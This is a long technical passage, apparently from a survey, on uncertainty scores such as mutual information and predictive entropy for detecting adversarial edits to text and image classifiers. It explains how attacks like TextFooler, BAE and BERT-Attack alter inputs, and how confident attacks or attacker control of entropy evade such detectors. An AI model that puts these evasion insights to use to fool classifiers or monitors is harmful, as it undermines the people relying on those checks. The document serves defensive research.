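Reverse mutual information swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence, so it measures the divergence from the mean to each sample. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) write in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* that Malinin and Gales introduced it for models that generate text one word at a time, where it is easier to estimate than mutual information. Expected pairwise KL compares the samples with one another instead of with the mean.

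These three divergences are linked. Splitting the logarithm in the pairwise score gives

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_s\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_s \parallel p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_s\sum_k p_{s,k}\log p_{s,k} \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_k \bar p_k \log p_{t,k}$$

Adding and subtracting $H(\bar p)$ turns the right side into

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_s H(p_s)}_{\text{mutual information}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \parallel p_t)}_{\text{reverse mutual information}}$$

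Expected pairwise KL is therefore the sum of the other two, which is why *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) calls it total mutual information. In the example, 0.326 + 0.455 = 0.781.

Schweighofer and colleagues prove the same identity for the whole posterior, but their formula for a finite number of samples divides by $T(T-1)$ instead of $T^2$. The double sum includes $T$ comparisons of a sample with itself, which all equal zero, and dividing by $T(T-1)$ excludes them from the average. With four samples, this raises the score from 0.781 to 1.042, and the identity no longer holds. If the samples are independent, however, dividing by $T(T-1)$ gives an estimate for the whole posterior that is correct on average. The choice changes the threshold but not the ranking of texts, if every text gets the same number of samples.

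Schweighofer and colleagues also explain the assumptions behind each divergence, starting from the mismatch between the model that makes the prediction and the unknown true model. For mutual information, a randomly sampled model makes the prediction, and the average of all samples stands in for the true model. Reverse mutual information swaps these roles, and expected pairwise KL uses random samples for both. If a single ordinary network supplies the label and the samples only check it, their framework points to another score, the average KL divergence from that network's prediction to each sampled model's prediction.

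### The link with variance

Many detectors use softmax variance because it is simple to compute. Smith and Gal, who call it somewhat ad hoc, explained its success by showing that it approximates mutual information. They replaced each logarithm with the first term of its series around 1, $\log p \approx p - 1$. Substituting this into the formula for mutual information and cancelling terms leaves

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \sum_k \mathrm{Var}(p_k)$$

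which is softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, relied on this result when they built a detector for images. They wanted to choose which units to drop so as to make the uncertainty as small as possible. Mutual information was too difficult to minimise directly, so they minimised the total variance instead.

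The approximation $\log p \approx p - 1$ is only accurate when $p$ is close to 1. For a class with a probability of 0.02, the true logarithm is −3.91 and the approximation gives −0.98. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, expand the entropy around the mean prediction instead. The first-order terms cancel because deviations from a mean average zero, and the second derivative of the entropy with respect to $p_k$ is $-1/p_k$, so

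$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}$$

With two classes, this simplifies to $\mathrm{Var}(p)/\big(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$, where $p$ is the probability of either class. The two formulas agree exactly when the mean is 0.5. In the example, they give 0.283 and 0.285, both below the true value of 0.326. Because their formula can fail when samples lie far apart, Toure and Stephens suggest checking the skewness of each class's probabilities, and they treat the formula as unreliable if the third-order term exceeds 30% of the second-order one. This check would not detect the error in the example, where the approximation is about 13% too low, because the four samples lie symmetrically around their mean and so have zero skewness.

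The formulas give different values when the classifier is confident. For samples of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, mutual information and the formula from Toure and Stephens both give 0.0013, but Smith and Gal's leading term is only 0.0001. A probability with mean $\bar p$ can't have a variance above $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so the variance must be small when the mean is near 0 or 1. Dividing by the mean partly corrects for this by giving more weight to small changes in the probability of an unlikely class. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, showing that mutual information depends on how random the labels are as well as on how much predictions vary.

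### Four texts compared

The table applies the scores to four invented texts, each with four samples. The disputed text has the same samples as before. An ambiguous sentence gets 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, and a clear one gets 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97. The last text is an adversarial input that the classifier confidently misclassifies, giving the wrong class 0.995, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.985. All entropies and divergences are in nats.

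| Score | Disputed | Ambiguous | Clear | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.688 | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| Expected entropy | 0.362 | 0.692 | 0.097 | 0.055 |
| Mutual information | 0.326 | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 |
| Reverse mutual information | 0.455 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |
| Expected pairwise KL | 0.781 | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |
| Softmax variance | 0.141 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
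| Variation ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is nearly the same for the two texts, and slightly higher for the ambiguous one. Expected entropy is far higher for the ambiguous text, which makes that text look more suspicious. Mutual information is over 300 times as high for the disputed text, and the other two divergences and softmax variance also separate the pair easily. The variation ratio is 0.5 for both texts because it depends only on which class each sample favors, so samples at 0.51 and 0.95 count equally as votes for the positive class.

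The ambiguous text has ten times the variance of the clear text but slightly less mutual information. Both values are tiny, so this would matter only for a detector with a very low threshold.

None of the scores identifies the confidently wrong text. Its samples agree with one another, so it scores no higher than the clear text in any row of the table.

### What a confident prediction rules out

Expected entropy can't be negative, so mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. If the average prediction gives one class 0.99, predictive entropy is 0.056, so mutual information is at most 0.056. Smith and Gal point out that an attacker who raises the probability of the wrong class far enough lowers predictive entropy, and mutual information has to fall with it. Because of the same bound, high mutual information guarantees high predictive entropy.

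With few samples, the limit on mutual information is tighter. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) proved that, for two classes and a given predictive entropy, mutual information is largest when every sample but one is completely certain. For example, if ten samples give a class an average probability of 0.99, mutual information is largest when nine give it 1 and one gives it 0.90. Even then it is only 0.023, less than half the predictive entropy. Mutual information also can't exceed $\log T$ for $T$ samples or $\log K$ for $K$ classes, whichever is smaller.

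These limits may matter more for larger models, which tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of image classifiers with 4 million to 41 million parameters. Mutual information made up a smaller share of predictive entropy in larger networks, falling to about 20% in the largest. They attribute only part of this fall to these limits.

Reverse mutual information and expected pairwise KL have no upper bound, because $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$ grows without limit as $q$'s probability for a class approaches zero while $p$'s does not. If the first sample in the disputed example changes from 0.95 to 0.9999, mutual information rises from 0.326 to 0.373, but reverse mutual information rises from 0.455 to 1.124. These scores can also exceed predictive entropy. If the nine values of 1 in the earlier set of ten samples are replaced with 0.999999, reverse mutual information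 is about 0.081, compared with a predictive entropy of 0.056.

A score without a ceiling could help against confident attacks, because it rises with disagreement that barely changes mutual information. But it depends on the exact size of very small probabilities. A probability that the computer rounds to zero can make the score infinite, so an implementation has to set a minimum probability, and the choice of minimum affects the score. Using the mean as the reference avoids this problem. Schweighofer and colleagues note that it is the only choice in their framework that guarantees a finite divergence.

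### Why the estimates come out too low

Mutual information computed from a few samples is too low on average. The samples help to determine their own mean, so they lie closer to it than to the mean of the whole posterior. Christensen and colleagues give the exact size of the gap for independent samples:

$$\text{true value} - \mathbb{E}[\text{estimate}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_T \parallel \bar p_\infty)\big]$$

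Here $\bar p_T$ is the mean of $T$ samples and $\bar p_\infty$ is the mean of the whole posterior. The variance of a mean is $1/T$ of the variance of a single sample. With the formula from Toure and Stephens, this makes the gap roughly $1/T$ of the mutual information, or about 10% with ten samples. Expected entropy doesn't have this bias, because it is a plain average. Predictive entropy is too low by the same absolute amount as mutual information.

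The estimate of a variance has a similar bias, which statisticians remove by multiplying by $T/(T-1)$. No single multiplier works exactly for mutual information, so Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, a general correction that leaves out one sample at a time and measures how much the estimate changes:

$$\hat I_{\text{corrected}} = T\,\hat I - \frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat I_{-i}$$

$\hat I$ is the original estimate, and $\hat I_{-i}$ is the estimate without sample $i$. The correction needs no extra passes through the classifier. On ensembles of image classifiers, it made the average estimate nearly independent of the number of networks, except when there were fewer networks than classes.

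The correction is less reliable with very few samples. In the disputed example it raises mutual information from 0.326 to 0.423, but only by raising predictive entropy to 0.784, above the two-class maximum of 0.693. The correction may not be worth making for detection. A bias that shrinks every score by about the same proportion hardly changes the ranking of texts, so AUROC should stay about the same. But a threshold chosen with 10 samples may not suit scores computed from 100.

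### The dispute over splitting uncertainty in two

The equation "predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information" is a mathematical fact. Predictive entropy is usually interpreted as total uncertainty, expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. Researchers disagree about this interpretation, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes the split as standard.

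Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, tested mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty against properties that a sensible measure should have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which is commonly represented by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for the positive class. In that case, predictive entropy is at its maximum of 0.693, but mutual information is only 0.193, and the remaining 0.5 counts as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum when half the sampled probabilities are 0 and the other half are 1. This is far from complete ignorance, since every probability in between has been ruled out. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among the samples more than ignorance.

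This criticism matters less for a detector than for a general theory of uncertainty, because conflict between samples may separate adversarial texts from clean ones whether or not it counts as "epistemic". The difference between conflict and ignorance still affects the ranking. An altered text that spreads the samples' predictions evenly across the range of probabilities will score lower than one that splits them into two groups, each confident in a different label.

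Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when all the samples shift by the same amount, even though their spread stays the same. They report 0.04 bits for samples spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for samples spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits (0.027 and 0.030 nats), so mutual information does change, but by much less than they report.

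*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) responded to such objections with measures that treat each class separately. Its variance-based measure stays the same when all the samples shift by the same amount. Toure and Stephens prefer a measure that depends on where the samples lie. They argue that a measure without this dependence must use plain variance, which is nearly zero for unlikely classes, and that these are often the classes that matter for safety.

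Mutual information cannot fall when the samples spread out around an unchanged mean, so the third objection to it is mistaken. Wimmer and colleagues state that it can fall, Toure and Stephens accept this, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists it among the known faults of mutual information. Entropy is a concave function, so spreading the samples around a fixed mean cannot raise expected entropy. Predictive entropy depends only on the mean, so it stays the same, and mutual information, which is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, can only rise or stay level. The example from Wimmer and colleagues does not support their claim because its mean moves from 0.7 to 0.5.

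Their argument against adding the two parts is stronger. A model that has seen no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both use the same scale, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the labels are random. Expected entropy can't show whether they are, because it is only the model's current estimate of that randomness and changes as the model learns. Wimmer and colleagues saw the problem in experiments with ensembles of ten image classifiers. When they shrank images of digits to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed and expected entropy rose, but mutual information stayed close to zero. *An Isotropic Approach* cites later work by Tomov and colleagues in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty became almost useless once the data were truly ambiguous. Text is often ambiguous, so this should worry anyone who relies on the split to ignore ambiguous sentences.

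Schweighofer and colleagues keep total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but redefine both parts. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty from predicting with the chosen model, so it describes that model rather than the world. Epistemic uncertainty is the additional uncertainty from using that model instead of the true one. The two parts then add up to the total by definition. The drawback is that a poor model can have high aleatoric uncertainty for a sentence that any reader would find clear.

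Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two concepts of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are too few for everything researchers want to describe. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects from a decision even after choosing the best action. Squared loss leads to variance, and logarithmic loss leads to entropy. In this view, mutual information estimates how much predictive entropy would fall with unlimited new data, and the estimate can be highly inaccurate. Their argument also suggests that no score in the table is the natural one for detection, because the losses in deciding whether to flag a text are missed attacks and wasted checks, and the formulas include neither.

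Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data would remove. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model and the information it receives. For example, "You have never seen anything like it" could be praise or criticism, but a classifier that also saw the reviewer's star rating could learn to tell which.

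*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition is incompatible with using mutual information as the measure. In the paper's example, a hidden coin flip determines the label of one kind of input, but the training data contain only another kind, whose labels give no information about the coin. Mutual information for the first kind stays at $\log 2$ however much of this training data is added, but a single labelled example of the first kind reduces it to zero. Adversarial texts could be in a similar position. If clean reviews contain no misspellings like "beuatiful", adding more clean reviews may not settle how the classifier should treat such words, whereas a few labelled misspellings might.

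Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble need not follow mutual information under the true posterior. If training pushes every network towards the same function, the disagreement shrinks to zero even though real uncertainty remains. In a simplified model of networks that fit their training data exactly, the disagreement equals the random noise in the starting weights multiplied by a factor the engineer chooses. Two ensembles with the same accuracy can therefore give very different scores to the same text, and a threshold set for one may be useless for the other.

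## Why adversarial text should make the samples disagree

Entropy and mutual information can detect an altered text only if the alteration makes the posterior samples' predictions less certain or less alike. Smith and Gal expected this because of the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images. The manifold is the small part of the space of possible inputs that real data occupy. Most grids of random pixels look like static, and most random strings of words aren't sentences. Training constrains a model's predictions on the manifold but barely constrains them elsewhere, so models with different plausible weights should extrapolate differently there.

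Yin and colleagues assume the same of text. In their malware study, Doan and colleagues argue that attackers look for the smallest change that fools the detector without breaking the program, which leads them to regions with few training examples.

For a text classifier, the argument needs four premises:

1. An attack moves the text away from the training data.
2. Posterior samples disagree about texts far from the training data.
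3. The detection score rises because of that disagreement.
4. Clean texts rarely cause the same disagreement.

### Do altered texts leave the training data?

Attacks often insert rare words. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues counted how often the original and replacement words occurred in the classifier's training data. Besides TextFooler and BAE, they studied PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary database, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to find words that fit the context. The table gives the median counts.

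| Attack | AG News, original | AG News, replacement | Yelp, original | Yelp, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |

At least one detector, FGWS, depends on this pattern. According to *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), it assumes that attackers prefer words the classifier rarely saw in training. BERT-Attack is the exception in the table. Hauser and colleagues suspect that its looser constraints let it find common words that fool the classifier.

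Nguyen and Luu (2022) tested the premise more directly in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. They turned each text into an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it, and trained a second network to generate embeddings like those of natural texts. They measured a text's distance from the manifold as the distance between its embedding and the closest one this network could generate. For all three language models tested, long film reviews from IMDB were clearly farther from the manifold after BERT-Attack altered them. Reviews with the same share of words swapped for random synonyms were about as close as clean ones.

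Swapping words is therefore not enough to move a text off the manifold, and rare words can't be the whole explanation, since BERT-Attack mostly uses common ones. Texts seem to leave the manifold when the swaps are chosen to change the prediction. Moving embeddings back towards the manifold also made BERT more accurate under attack. TextFooler cut its accuracy on IMDB to 2.3%, but only to 44.2% when BERT classified the closest generated embedding instead of the original. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) builds a more recent detector on the same idea.

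The distances may have a simpler cause, however. Nguyen and Luu treat the manifold as separate clusters, and an attack that stops as soon as the label flips could leave a text between two of them. The text would then be far from both clusters only because it is halfway from one class to another.

An edited sentence can also be ordinary English. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing replacement words. Swaps guided by the model's gradients tended to produce nonsense, but swaps suggested by a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words, were much more readable and still succeeded as attacks.

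### Attacks that change the true label

Some altered texts look ordinary because they are no longer adversarial. Yin and colleagues cite a sentence about new movies having "a bright sheen", which BAE changed to "a bad sheen". The new sentence resembles negative reviews in the training data, so every posterior sample should confidently and correctly classify it as negative, and every uncertainty score should be low. To flag it, a detector would need evidence that someone had edited the text, which the predictions don't contain.

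Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to relabel altered texts that their detector had caught or missed. The table shows how often the workers chose the sentiment opposite to the original label.

| Dataset and attack | Flipped, among texts caught | Flipped, among texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% |
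| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% |

The detector caught 45.9% of the BAE texts on SST-2. If the relabelled texts are typical, leaving out texts whose sentiment flipped would raise this to about 65%. Label changes therefore explain many of the misses, but not all.

Estimates of how often attacks spoil a text vary widely. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks they studied did not preserve meaning, but they calculated this from ratings of single-word swaps, not full texts. Crowd workers saw each swap with a few surrounding words and rated it from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of BAE's scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree" that the meaning was the same. Hauser and colleagues then assumed that an attack preserves meaning only if every swap does, and that swaps are independent. At 24% per swap, an attack with three swaps has a 1.4% chance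 of preserving meaning. Averaged over the number of swaps in real attacks, the chance was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The researchers believe the true figures are probably even lower, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once.

Keeping the meaning is a stricter test than keeping the label. Changing "waiter" to "chef" alters the meaning of a complaint but not its sentiment. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people label short reviews, some of them altered by one of nine attacks. They chose the correct sentiment for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from the originals, but for BAE it was 55.4%, little better than guessing. So most of TextFooler's texts seem to keep their sentiment, and the estimate of 96% to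 99% is a poor guide to how many labels change. People also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals, so the 13.6% of flipped labels among the BAE texts that Yin and colleagues caught on SST-2 may be mostly ordinary disagreement between readers.

Newer attacks differ just as much in how often they preserve meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that only 7% of a sample of altered fact-checking texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of the sample came from attacks on an adversarially trained classifier, which may have forced larger changes. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), a language model rewrote claims using persuasion techniques. After the researchers dropped eight of the 23 techniques for changing the verdict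 too often, annotators' verdicts matched the original label for 90.2% of the claims.

### What an ideal Bayesian model would guarantee

A text's distance from the training data helps a detector only if the posterior samples disagree about that text. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an ideal Bayesian classifier with two classes has no adversarial examples. They define an adversarial example as either a meaningless input with a confident prediction or a small change that turns one confident prediction into the opposite one. A prediction is confident if its probability exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, typically with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This definition excludes many texts that count as adversarial elsewhere, such as a positive review that a classifier calls negative with a probability of 0.6.

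The ideal model has to meet two conditions:

- It gives the correct label with probability 1 to every training input and to every version of that input that a label-preserving transformation can produce.
- Its mutual information exceeds $H(\varepsilon)$ everywhere except in small neighbourhoods of those inputs, where its prediction stays confident. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.325 nats.

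The proof considers two cases. Inside a neighbourhood, the model confidently predicts the label of the input at its centre, so a small change can't produce a confident prediction of the other class. Outside the neighbourhoods, mutual information is high and can't exceed predictive entropy. With $\bar p$ as the average probability of the positive class and $I$ as the mutual information,

$$H(\bar p) \ge I > H(\varepsilon) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon < \bar p < 1-\varepsilon$$

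The model is therefore not confident, and the input isn't adversarial by this definition.

Without the first condition, a model could pass by being unsure about everything it had not seen in training. Gal and Smith illustrate this with an artificial dataset whose two classes lie on concentric spheres. An ordinary network trained on 50 million such points still had adversarial examples on the spheres, so an adversarial input can lie on the manifold. A network whose predictions can't change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the others correctly.

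Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove that such a model exists. The second condition also assumes most of what a detector needs, which is that uncertainty rises quickly enough away from the data. Their experiments suggest that a very good approximation of the posterior can come close to such a model. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial digit images whose probabilities they could calculate, and less probable images had higher mutual information. A strong attack changed the predicted label of 97% of images for an ordinary network and 32% for the Hamiltonian network, while random noise of the same size changed 3% and 23%. On attacked images, the ordinary network's predictions had an average entropy of 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the Hamiltonian network.

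### Where real classifiers fall short

Practical methods approximate the posterior less well, and dropout in particular leaves regions far from the data where the network is still confident. On ordinary images of handwritten digits, Gal and Smith's attack changed the label 37% of the time for a dropout network and 26% for an ensemble of four. When they allowed larger changes to the images, the rates rose to 91% and 79%.

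Galinkin (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?*, compared ordinary and dropout networks on two image datasets and concluded that they were about equally vulnerable to attack. Across the eight comparisons, attacks succeeded on average 71% of the time against ordinary networks and 65% against dropout networks, so dropout may have helped a little. Galinkin did not measure whether the dropout networks were uncertain when attacks succeeded.

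The first condition is harder to meet for text. Engineers can build rotation invariance into a network, but they have no list of all the edits that preserve a review's sentiment. A classifier that handled every synonym and misspelling correctly would hardly need a detector. And because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, the neighbourhood of a training sentence in the proof may contain no other sentence.

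Posterior samples may also agree on a mistake because they learned it from the same data. Hauser and colleagues checked in which class each word was most frequent, relative to the total number of words in that class. On AG News, 67% of the words that TextFooler removed were most frequent in the correct class, but only 25% of its replacements were, about what chance would give with four classes. For BAE's replacements, the figure was 9%. Many replacements are thus evidence for a wrong topic, and every posterior sample trained on those news items could learn the same association. When a word is rare, the association may be weak enough for samples to differ. But BERT-Attack's replacements are common words, and only 23% of them were most frequent in the correct class.

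*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests a more general reason why the samples might agree. It attributes adversarial images to an enormous mismatch between what people and networks recognise as belonging to a class, and speculates that a vast number of gibberish texts could each make a language model confidently predict the same next word. If networks with different weights make the same confident predictions on such inputs, comparing those predictions will not reveal that the inputs are adversarial.

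### Distance from the data and closeness to the boundary

A text may score high because it is close to the decision boundary, where the top two classes are equally probable, rather than because it is far from the training data. Attacks that stop when the label flips tend to leave texts just past this boundary, whether or not the texts are unusual. Yin and colleagues examined a detector by Yoo and colleagues that scores texts by how densely the training data surround them. The adversarial texts it caught had smaller gaps between the probabilities of the top two classes than those it missed. Yin and colleagues concluded that detectors of this kind find texts near the boundary rather than adversarial texts.

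Predictive entropy is always high near the boundary. Mutual information need not be, but it depends on position too. Take a classifier with two classes, and let $z$ be the difference between their raw scores, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $z$ has a small variance $s^2$ across the posterior samples, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx p^2(1-p)^2 s^2, \qquad \text{mutual information} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,s^2$$

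The second formula follows from the first and from Toure and Stephens's approximation. The same disagreement in raw scores produces about five times as much mutual information at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.95$, and about 28 times as much softmax variance. A text near the boundary can therefore have higher mutual information and softmax variance than a confidently classified clean text, even if its raw scores vary no more across the samples.

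The difference matters to a defender because an attacker can move away from the boundary by searching until the model gives the wrong label a high probability. Researchers have to compare altered and clean texts with similar confidence to find out whether a score also responds to distance, so Yin and colleagues also tested far-boundary attacks.

The clearest evidence that mutual information can respond to distance from the training data comes from images. Smith and Gal blended pairs of handwritten digits. Averaging the pixels produced two overlaid digits, unlike anything in the training data, while averaging the digits' compressed codes and rebuilding an image produced a plausible digit that could belong to either class. Predictive entropy was high for both. Mutual information rose sharply for the overlaid digits but stayed roughly level for the plausible ones. Images halfway between 3,000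 random pairs showed the same difference.

### Clean texts that cause disagreement

That result also suggests that mutual information could ignore an ambiguous film review that predictive entropy would flag. But mutual information does not prevent false alarms on unfamiliar clean texts, such as reviews that use new slang, are written in a dialect or mention a subject missing from the training data. An accidental "beuatiful" also gives the classifier exactly the same input as a deliberate one, so no score computed from the predictions could distinguish them. Flagging both would still be useful if the classifier gets both wrong.

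In malware detection, Doan and colleagues present this sensitivity as an advantage because uncertainty also reveals concept drift, the gradual appearance of programs unlike those in the training data. A malware analyst may want to see new kinds of program, but a moderator looking for attacks has little use for posts flagged only because they discuss a new film. Uncertainty can also rise on familiar kinds of input. Galinkin found that dropout networks were substantially more confident on their training images than on images they had not seen.

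Nguyen and Luu's clean reviews stayed close to the manifold, but they came from the same collection as the training data. A website's users write more varied texts. Even in standard collections, some unaltered reviews look odd to people. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 87% of the adversarial texts whose meaning was "not clear" and 26% of those whose meaning was "very clear".

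## Which measure works best on images, malware and speech

Mutual information usually separates adversarial from clean inputs better than predictive entropy on images and malware, but entropy has done better on speech. In several image and malware experiments, adversarial inputs had lower entropy than clean ones, so a detector that flagged high entropy did worse than random guessing. The results depend heavily on how researchers made the attacks and how varied their posterior samples were.

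### Photographs that fool the classifier with confidence

Smith and Gal ran their main detection experiment on photographs of cats and dogs. They replaced the last layer of a pretrained ResNet classifier with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and made 20 predictions for each image. They computed predictive entropy and mutual information from these predictions. For comparison, they computed the entropy of a single prediction from the same weights with dropout switched off.

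They used three attacks. The fast gradient attack changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount $\epsilon$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

$J$ is the classifier's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class. The sign of the gradient determines whether the attack brightens or darkens a pixel. The basic iterative attack takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The momentum iterative attack also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The table gives AUROCs, and its last column shows how often each attack changed the dropout network's label.

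| Attack | $\epsilon$ | Entropy, one prediction | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| Momentum iterative | 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |
| Fast gradient | 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 91.7% |
| Momentum iterative | 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 90.7% |
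| Fast gradient | 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 54.7% |

Only mutual information had an AUROC above 0.5 in every row, and its best result was a modest 0.728. Against the fast gradient attack, it did little better than guessing, and that slight advantage came from images that hadn't changed the classifier's label. When Smith and Gal left those images out, its AUROC fell from 0.557 to 0.497 at the smaller attack strength and from 0.529 to 0.491 at the larger.

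An AUROC of 0.071 means that the adversarial image had the lower entropy in about 93% of pairs. Smith and Gal suggest that many of the clean photographs were ambiguous to the network, and that it was more confident about adversarial images than about natural ones. Its confidence in adversarial images seems to matter more, because they must have lower entropy than most of the clear photographs too for the figure to reach 93%. The iterative attacks keep lowering the probability of the correct class after the label has flipped, and with only two classes, any probability that "cat" loses goes to "dog".

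Smith and Gal's choice of comparison images probably made entropy look worse. Their negatives included photographs with random noise as well as clean ones, so a detector couldn't succeed by flagging every damaged image. Noise tends to make a classifier less certain, which lowers the AUROC of any score that rises with uncertainty. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. If half the negatives were noisy and all of these had higher entropy than every adversarial image, an overall AUROC of 0.071 would still imply only 0.142 on the clean half.

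In Smith and Gal's table, every attack changed the label more often with dropout on than with dropout off. For example, the basic iterative attack at the smaller strength changed it 90.0% of the time with dropout on and 75.7% with it off. The table therefore doesn't support their further conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. Some of the gap may be an artefact, since dropout predictions vary from run to run and dropout made this network less accurate.

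### Flagging low entropy instead

If Smith and Gal had flagged inputs with low entropy as adversarial, entropy's AUROC would have been 0.929 against the basic iterative attack at the smaller strength and 0.952 against the momentum attack. Entropy would have outperformed mutual information in five of the six rows. However, a defender has to decide whether to flag high or low entropy before seeing the attack.

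Schweighofer and colleagues found that whether a detector should flag high or low entropy can depend on the attack, even when the network, the images and the limit on pixel changes stay the same. They trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on datasets of small images, attacked one network in each ensemble, and compared images that this network had classified correctly with altered versions that fooled it. The network's entropy rose under the fast gradient attack but fell under projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that starts from a random point near the original image.

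When Schweighofer and colleagues reversed all the scores for PGD, low entropy in the attacked network became the best detection score. They don't recommend it as a defence, because it relies on knowing that the attack has made the network very confident. An attacker could also limit how far the entropy moves from its original value.

A low-entropy alarm would raise false alarms even without a careful attacker, since it flags the clean inputs that the classifier is most confident about. The cats-and-dogs network was uncertain about many clean photographs, so adversarial images could have lower entropy than those photographs. If a text classifier gives a probability of 0.999 to most clean reviews, their entropy is already so close to zero that adversarial reviews could hardly have less.

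Attackers can also choose whether to raise or lower predictive entropy. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that attacks on networks trained on handwritten digits raised the entropy of digit images and lowered that of unfamiliar images from another dataset, though lowering entropy was harder.

A defender could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, but keeping the false positive rate at 10% would then require stricter thresholds, for instance allowing 5% of clean inputs on each side. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, avoid choosing a direction by testing whole batches of images. They argue that the internal features of adversarial images may be either more or less spread out than those of clean ones, so part of their test looks for any difference in spread. This spread is measured across different images, not across posterior samples.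 With batches of ten images and pixel changes of at most 4/255, the test detected almost every adversarial batch. However, it doesn't identify which images in a mixed batch are adversarial, and harmless changes in the incoming images can also trigger it.

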